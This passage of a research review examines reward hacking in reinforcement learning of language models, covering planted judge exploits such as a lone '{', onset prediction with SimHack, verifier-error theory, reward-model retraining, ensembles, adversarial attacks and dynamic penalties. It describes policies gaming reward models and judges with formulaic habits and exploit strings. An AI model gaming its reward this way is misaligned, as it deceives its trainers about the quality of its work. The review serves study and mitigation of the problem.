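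The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Repeating the experiment with problems from one source would give stronger evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar effect in coding, where an easier training set slowed reward hacking and made it less common. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rates, so easier problems can reduce hacking for longer than the 300 steps Lyu and colleagues observed, at least in that setting.

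### Why another pattern can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it becomes less informative as the policy changes. In six of the 22 runs with exploitation, a second pattern crossed the threshold later. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

The second run in the table shows why. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses, compared with 69% of those with "{" and 86% of those with "Thought process:". But the policy wrote "{" nearly four times as often. Multiplying each pattern's propensity by its difference from the average acceptance rate gives 0.0246 × (0.69 − 0.21) = 0.012 for "{" and 0.0066 × (0.86 − 0.21) = 0.004 for "Thought process:", so "{" spread faster at first.

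As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%. Answering "{" was then no better than average, while "Thought process:" was still accepted 17 points more often than average. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{". But a pattern with a higher false-positive rate can take over only if the policy still writes it. In the first run, the claims of proof had disappeared from the policy's answers before training could reinforce them.

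The false-positive rate may therefore predict the result of long training better than it predicts the first exploit. With natural reward models, this would be a reason to use perturbation tests, which measure how much reward a feature adds. Lyu and colleagues didn't test such a prediction, and six takeovers are too few to estimate how reliable it would be.

### Would this happen without planted patterns?

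None of the unplanted control runs led to exploitation, but they were probably much too short to show that the judges are safe. At an exposure of 0.03, the timing rule predicts exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps, although this is far outside the range of the data. Rare patterns might also disappear before the judge rewards them often enough.

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, much more than most natural training data would contain. The two-pattern runs were more realistic, but they covered only two judges. All the runs used one small policy, integer-answer maths problems and a fixed list of patterns. A larger policy may find exploits that aren't on any list, and nobody can calculate a pattern's exposure before identifying it.

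Judges also vary too much for a general estimate of the risk. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. An exposure threshold derived from the first four judges correctly predicted whether exploitation occurred in eight of nine runs with the other three, so the method seems to work on new judges even though their flaws differ.

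It is also hard to measure how likely a policy is to use a very rare exploit. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate this by starting the policy's answers with reasoning that makes the exploit more likely, then correcting for the change. Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a separate project, reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that when Qwen 3 models learn to hack one coding problem, they tend not to hack others as a result. If so, exposure would have less effect, because rewarding an exploit on one problem would do little to spread it to the next.

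### Features that come with real answers

A lone bracket replaces the answer, but a list or a reassuring phrase usually comes with one, so how far the list or phrase spreads also depends on how good those answers are. Exposure doesn't account for the quality of the answers, but the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted provide some evidence about its effect.

An odds ratio compares how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

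| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset, step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. This order would occur by chance one time in 36. However, Wang, Hao and colleagues don't report how common each feature was at the start, so propensity could explain part of the order. The rigid structure may also have appeared later because it is difficult to produce.

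For a graded reward model, the natural counterpart of exposure would be the feature's propensity multiplied by how far above average answers with the feature score. We could estimate both factors from the policy's samples, whereas a perturbation test measures only how much the feature itself adds to the score.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

A developer who knows which weakness a policy will exploit first still doesn't know how long training can safely continue. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on flaws in the reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this with 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters as the policies.

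Most of the runs had a loophole that let the policy write its own tests. Onset was the first training step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Even with the same starting policy, onset depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. Onset tended to come earlier with more responses per prompt, probably because rare hacks were more likely to appear and earn a reward.

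Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or any other response to each prompt. At every step it draws responses at random, then updates the probabilities:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The values of α and β depend on the responses drawn and on effects the simulator learned from real runs. The first term strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, while the second lets a hack on one prompt make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset times.

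They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted onset for the larger one under eight training recipes. The predicted median differed from the actual one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. For comparison, they also predicted the median of five runs from the median of five other runs with the same recipe. The average error was 23.5%, so onset times vary a lot even with the same recipe. This is a reason for caution about differences such as step 91 versus step 116 in the table above, where each onset comes from a single run.

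SimHack's accuracy is somewhat less impressive than it first appears. Both errors are zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never became dominant, so the researchers set onset to the last step. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. With only eight recipes, the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

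The most useful result may be that the order of the prompts affects when hacking starts. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Hacking is rarer on easy problems, but Deng and colleagues suggest that putting them first leaves the hard ones together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. They don't test this explanation separately. Four orders that they designed with the simulator's help delayed the real onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

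### When hacks crowd out correct answers

An exploit competes with correct answers as well as with other exploits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this competition for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts, and let h be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correctness is then

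p(1 − h)

The reward depends only on p, so training can raise the reward while correctness falls.

In the simplest case, the policy has one logit for correct answers, one for hacks and one for rejected answers. The growth rule of Shang and colleagues then implies that the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

(1 − p) × (share of hacks − share of correct answers)

Hacks gain on correct answers only if they are already more common, which means that h exceeds one half.

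Real policies share weights between responses, so the threshold can differ. Let s_C, s_H and s_R be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that h grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + h‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so hacking can reinforce itself. In the three-logit case, the terms are −1 and 2h, so the threshold is again one half.

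In simulations with a simple policy, correctness fell throughout when h started at 50%, rose and then fell when h started at 30%, and kept rising when h started at 10%. The decline at 30% shows that hacks can lower correctness without starting as the majority.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to convert six digits into twelve by fixed rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two correct but at least one of the other ten wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

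Training can go this badly, but the fine-tuning had made the collapse likely. Hacks made up 56% of accepted responses at the start, and the prompt gave the model an answer to copy. A second mixture, in which hacks started at 61% of accepted responses, led to a similar collapse. Neither experiment tests a language model that rarely hacks at the start.

In Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern experiments, the first exploited pattern started at only about 6% to 8% of the responses that the judge accepted, yet it still spread. The three-logit calculation would predict that correct answers win easily from there. A likely reason for the mismatch is that "{" earns a reward on most problems, so an update that makes it more likely on one prompt usually helps on the next. Each maths problem needs its own solution, so learning to solve one hard problem may help little with another. Correct answers also compete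 less on hard prompts because the policy rarely finds them.

The same reasoning explains why exposure predicts well for Lyu and colleagues while the initial hacking rate predicts poorly for Deng and colleagues. In Lyu's study, the patterns compete within the same run, under the same learning rate and prompt order, so which one comes first depends largely on the rewards each receives early on. Deng's study compares runs in which these settings differ and there is essentially one loophole. The initial hacking rate is nearly the same as exposure in that case, but it can't account for how quickly the policy learns from each reward or which prompts come next.

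All three studies depend on knowing which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts generally can't show this, because a verifier that makes no mistakes could have produced the same record. Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by testing judges on text that is wrong by construction. Outside labels can help with unknown exploits. When Moya and colleagues checked about a quarter of the accepted responses (72 per run) and used the labels to push the policy away from hacks, correctness rose to 95.2% instead of falling.

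## Can a policy still exploit a reward model after its known inconsistencies are fixed?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy began exploiting another within 10 or 20 steps. But they had planted both patterns. A reward model without planted weaknesses might have so few serious ones that a developer could find and fix them all. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They retrained a reward model on examples of the exploits that a policy had found, then trained a policy with the new version.

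### Retraining on known exploits

The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, wrote the counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgments. The researchers estimated true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks with simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

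With the original reward model, the reward rose throughout 200 steps of training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. About half of the fall in MindEval came from the criterion that rates whether replies are natural or formulaic. Scores on the other four criteria also fell, so the decline wasn't only stylistic.

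In a separate run, the language model GLM 5.2 regularly read samples of the policy's replies and described 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used these to build about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and was scored above the 75th percentile by the original reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt showed at least one habit. They then trained a new reward model on the original data plus these pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original.

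When the policy was trained with the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, so retraining didn't prevent reward hacking. The paper plots these curves without giving the peak or final scores, so it's unclear whether retraining delayed the decline or made it milder.

GLM 5.2 found 15 habits with the new reward model, which Baldo and colleagues call mostly different from the original 20. Their descriptions only partly support this:

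| With the original reward model | With the retrained reward model |
| --- | --- |
| Asking several questions at once | The same, listed under two titles |
| Restating the patient's words before a question | The same, listed under two titles |
| Explaining the clinical reasons for an exercise | Explaining the clinical reasons for discussing a topic |
| Offering a menu of next steps | Offering a menu of answers to a question |
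| No close match | Extremely short replies, such as "Night." |
| No close match | Generic sign-offs |
| No close match | Calling the patient's own observation "really useful" |
| No close match | Asking what the patient noticed during an exercise not yet done |
| No close match | Asking abstract questions about inner experience |

By this rough count, six of the 15 habits nearly repeat earlier ones, five are new, and four, such as giving overly detailed instructions, fall in between. So the retraining probably didn't fully fix the known weaknesses. A perturbation test, such as removing the extra question from a reply and scoring it again, could have checked this directly, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

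Old habits may have returned because the preferred replies in the new training pairs already had high rewards. If replies with bad habits had scored like the policy's other replies, the original reward model would have ranked about 88% of the new pairs correctly, and training on such pairs changes it little. The real share is probably lower, since GLM 5.2 looked for habits in high-scoring replies.

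Two of the five new habits involve replies that are too short. Many of the original 20 made replies longer, so retraining may have introduced a new bias by teaching the reward model to score shorter replies higher in general. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they tried retraining only on the counselling task.

### Why a fixed list leaves weaknesses behind

A list of perturbations covers only the features its designer thought of. Training increases any feature that earns reward and varies across the policy's answers, even if no one has identified it.

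The earlier Gaussian example can show what happens when a developer fixes only some biases. Suppose that the reward is quality plus four irrelevant features, all independent with a variance of 1, and that each unit of a feature costs the user half a unit of value. The table shows the average changes after training at a KL divergence of 2 nats:

| Biases left | Change in quality | Change in each remaining feature | Change in true value |
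| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |

A developer who knew of only two biases could remove both, and the reward model would then pass every test on the list. Training would no longer make the policy worse, but it wouldn't improve it either. If training reached the same KL divergence as before, each remaining feature would move further, because that divergence would be spread over fewer features. Under a fixed KL penalty, the remaining features would move exactly as far as before.

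In the example, removing one bias leaves the others unchanged. Retraining a real reward model is less precise and could strengthen or weaken biases that nobody listed. Fixing the visible form of a problem may also leave its cause in place. In the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds of patching because many patches addressed the wording rather than the mechanism.

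*Preference Instability in Reward Models* measures how well a repair transfers to perturbations it wasn't built for. The repair uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as many features, only a few of them active at once. A small add-on learns from these features how to correct the score, while the reward model itself stays unchanged. One kind of perturbation adds a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The table shows results for a Skywork reward model on safety-related pairs that the perturbations had flipped:

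| Perturbation | Correct rankings restored | AUROC for detecting the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings and endorsements used to build the repair | 81.3% | 0.984 |
| New ones with a different vocabulary | 68.7% | 0.975 |
| Paraphrases by the language model used to build the repair | 20.5% | 0.988 |
| Paraphrases by a different language model | 17.8% | 0.896 |

The repair transferred fairly well to new warnings and endorsements but restored few of the rankings that paraphrases had flipped, even for the familiar paraphraser. On other reward models and data, it restored up to 82% of the rankings flipped by paraphrases. Detection was much more reliable than repair. However, developers could simulate all the perturbations in advance. The study also doesn't use the repaired reward models for training or selection, so it provides no evidence about policy quality or reward hacking.

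### Agreement between reward models

Developers can also look for errors without listing features. If several reward models disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so developers could lower the policy's reward for such answers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model as the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rewards, the lowest of the five scores and

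average score − λ × variance of the scores

With best-of-n, neither cautious reward led to overoptimization, even at n = 12,500. The selected answers were up to 30% better than those selected with a single reward model, and up to 75% better when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels. With flipped labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization.

Under PPO, the cautious ensemble rewards reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality. An ensemble with a small KL penalty can therefore prevent overoptimization rather than just delay it, at least over the 3,000 steps in this experiment.

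But these experiments favored ensembles because the label errors were random. Suppose that member i gives the score q + b + ε_i, where b is a bias shared by all members and ε_i is an independent error. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the independent error to a fifth but leaves b unchanged. The variance penalty doesn't correct for b either, because a shared bias causes no disagreement between members.

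Human preference data can give every reward model in an ensemble the same bias. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data for summaries and a helpful assistant, and also trained a policy to write factually accurate summaries. They pretrained five copies of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, to compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't.

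Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. In best-of-n summarization, summaries chosen by ensembles of separately pretrained reward models beat ordinary outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for single reward models. The separately pretrained ensembles also showed the least overoptimization under PPO.

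The judge in those comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have made the same errors as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences.

Some habits spread under the ensembles just as they did under individual members:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
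- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- The policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models in an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from the training data. The results fit this explanation, though they didn't edit the answers to isolate each habit's effect on the reward. Agreement is consistency across reward models rather than across wordings, and it can't reveal an error that every model makes.

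### Searching for failures

Optimization can also find weaknesses before the real training begins. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. Its reward was

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from another reward model. The attacker earned this only if R₁ was above the average score of an ordinary policy's answers. It therefore learned to write answers that one reward model rated highly and the other rated very low.

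The attacks exposed a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had produced a worse answer with a higher score. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases, but an attack counted as a success only if it made the answer worse, which a good synonym doesn't do. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the reward models were nearly invariant to synonyms.

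To fix the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacks with better ordinary answers and retrained it from scratch. They then attacked the new version and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

With this fix, the policy in the experiments with real preference data stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many RLHF steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which gave little sign of the improvement in RLHF.

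It is less certain whether searching works better than a fixed list of perturbations, because Bukharin and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on synonyms or style changes for comparison. The closest comparison is with RRM, which adds randomly chosen answers to other questions. RRM was a strong baseline, but training was more stable with the failures found by searching. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

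The choice of pairs may be why this retraining delayed hacking, while the benefit of the counselling retraining is unclear. Bukharin and colleagues added only pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly, and they searched again after the first fix. But like an ensemble, the search can miss answers that both reward models overrate, because the attacker gets little reward for finding them. Exploits may therefore remain even though attacks failed after two rounds. The whole process took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

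Exploits may have enough in common for a detector to catch some that it wasn't trained on. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking policy together with a detector that reads the reward model's internal state (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). They report that a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If this holds more widely, developers wouldn't need to identify every exploit in advance.

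### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues propose to leave the reward model as it is and respond to exploits as they appear. In their method, Dynalize, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers every five steps, with their rewards, and can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller language model checks every answer against the active penalties, and the policy receives

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

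A penalty is dropped once none of the sampled answers trigger it. The researchers tested Dynalize on counselling and on short stories, using an existing creative-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100:

| Task | Training reward | Peak score | Score at step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
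| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the penalties, scores peaked higher and then fell only a little, less than they had without them. Some fall is likely whenever the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. With only 200 steps, it's unclear whether the penalties prevent hacking or only slow it. The penalties also raised MindEval scores when used with the retrained reward model, so the two fixes can work together.

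GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the results, which could have favoured Dynalize. But two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and gave Dynalize at least as large an advantage. Human raters would have been a stronger check, especially for counselling. At the end of training, about half of Dynalize's advantage in counselling came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, which the penalties target most directly.

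Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in the policy's answers. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty that covered them. GLM 5.2 must also recognise the habit as a flaw. If it shares the reward model's mistake, the policy can keep exploiting that mistake.
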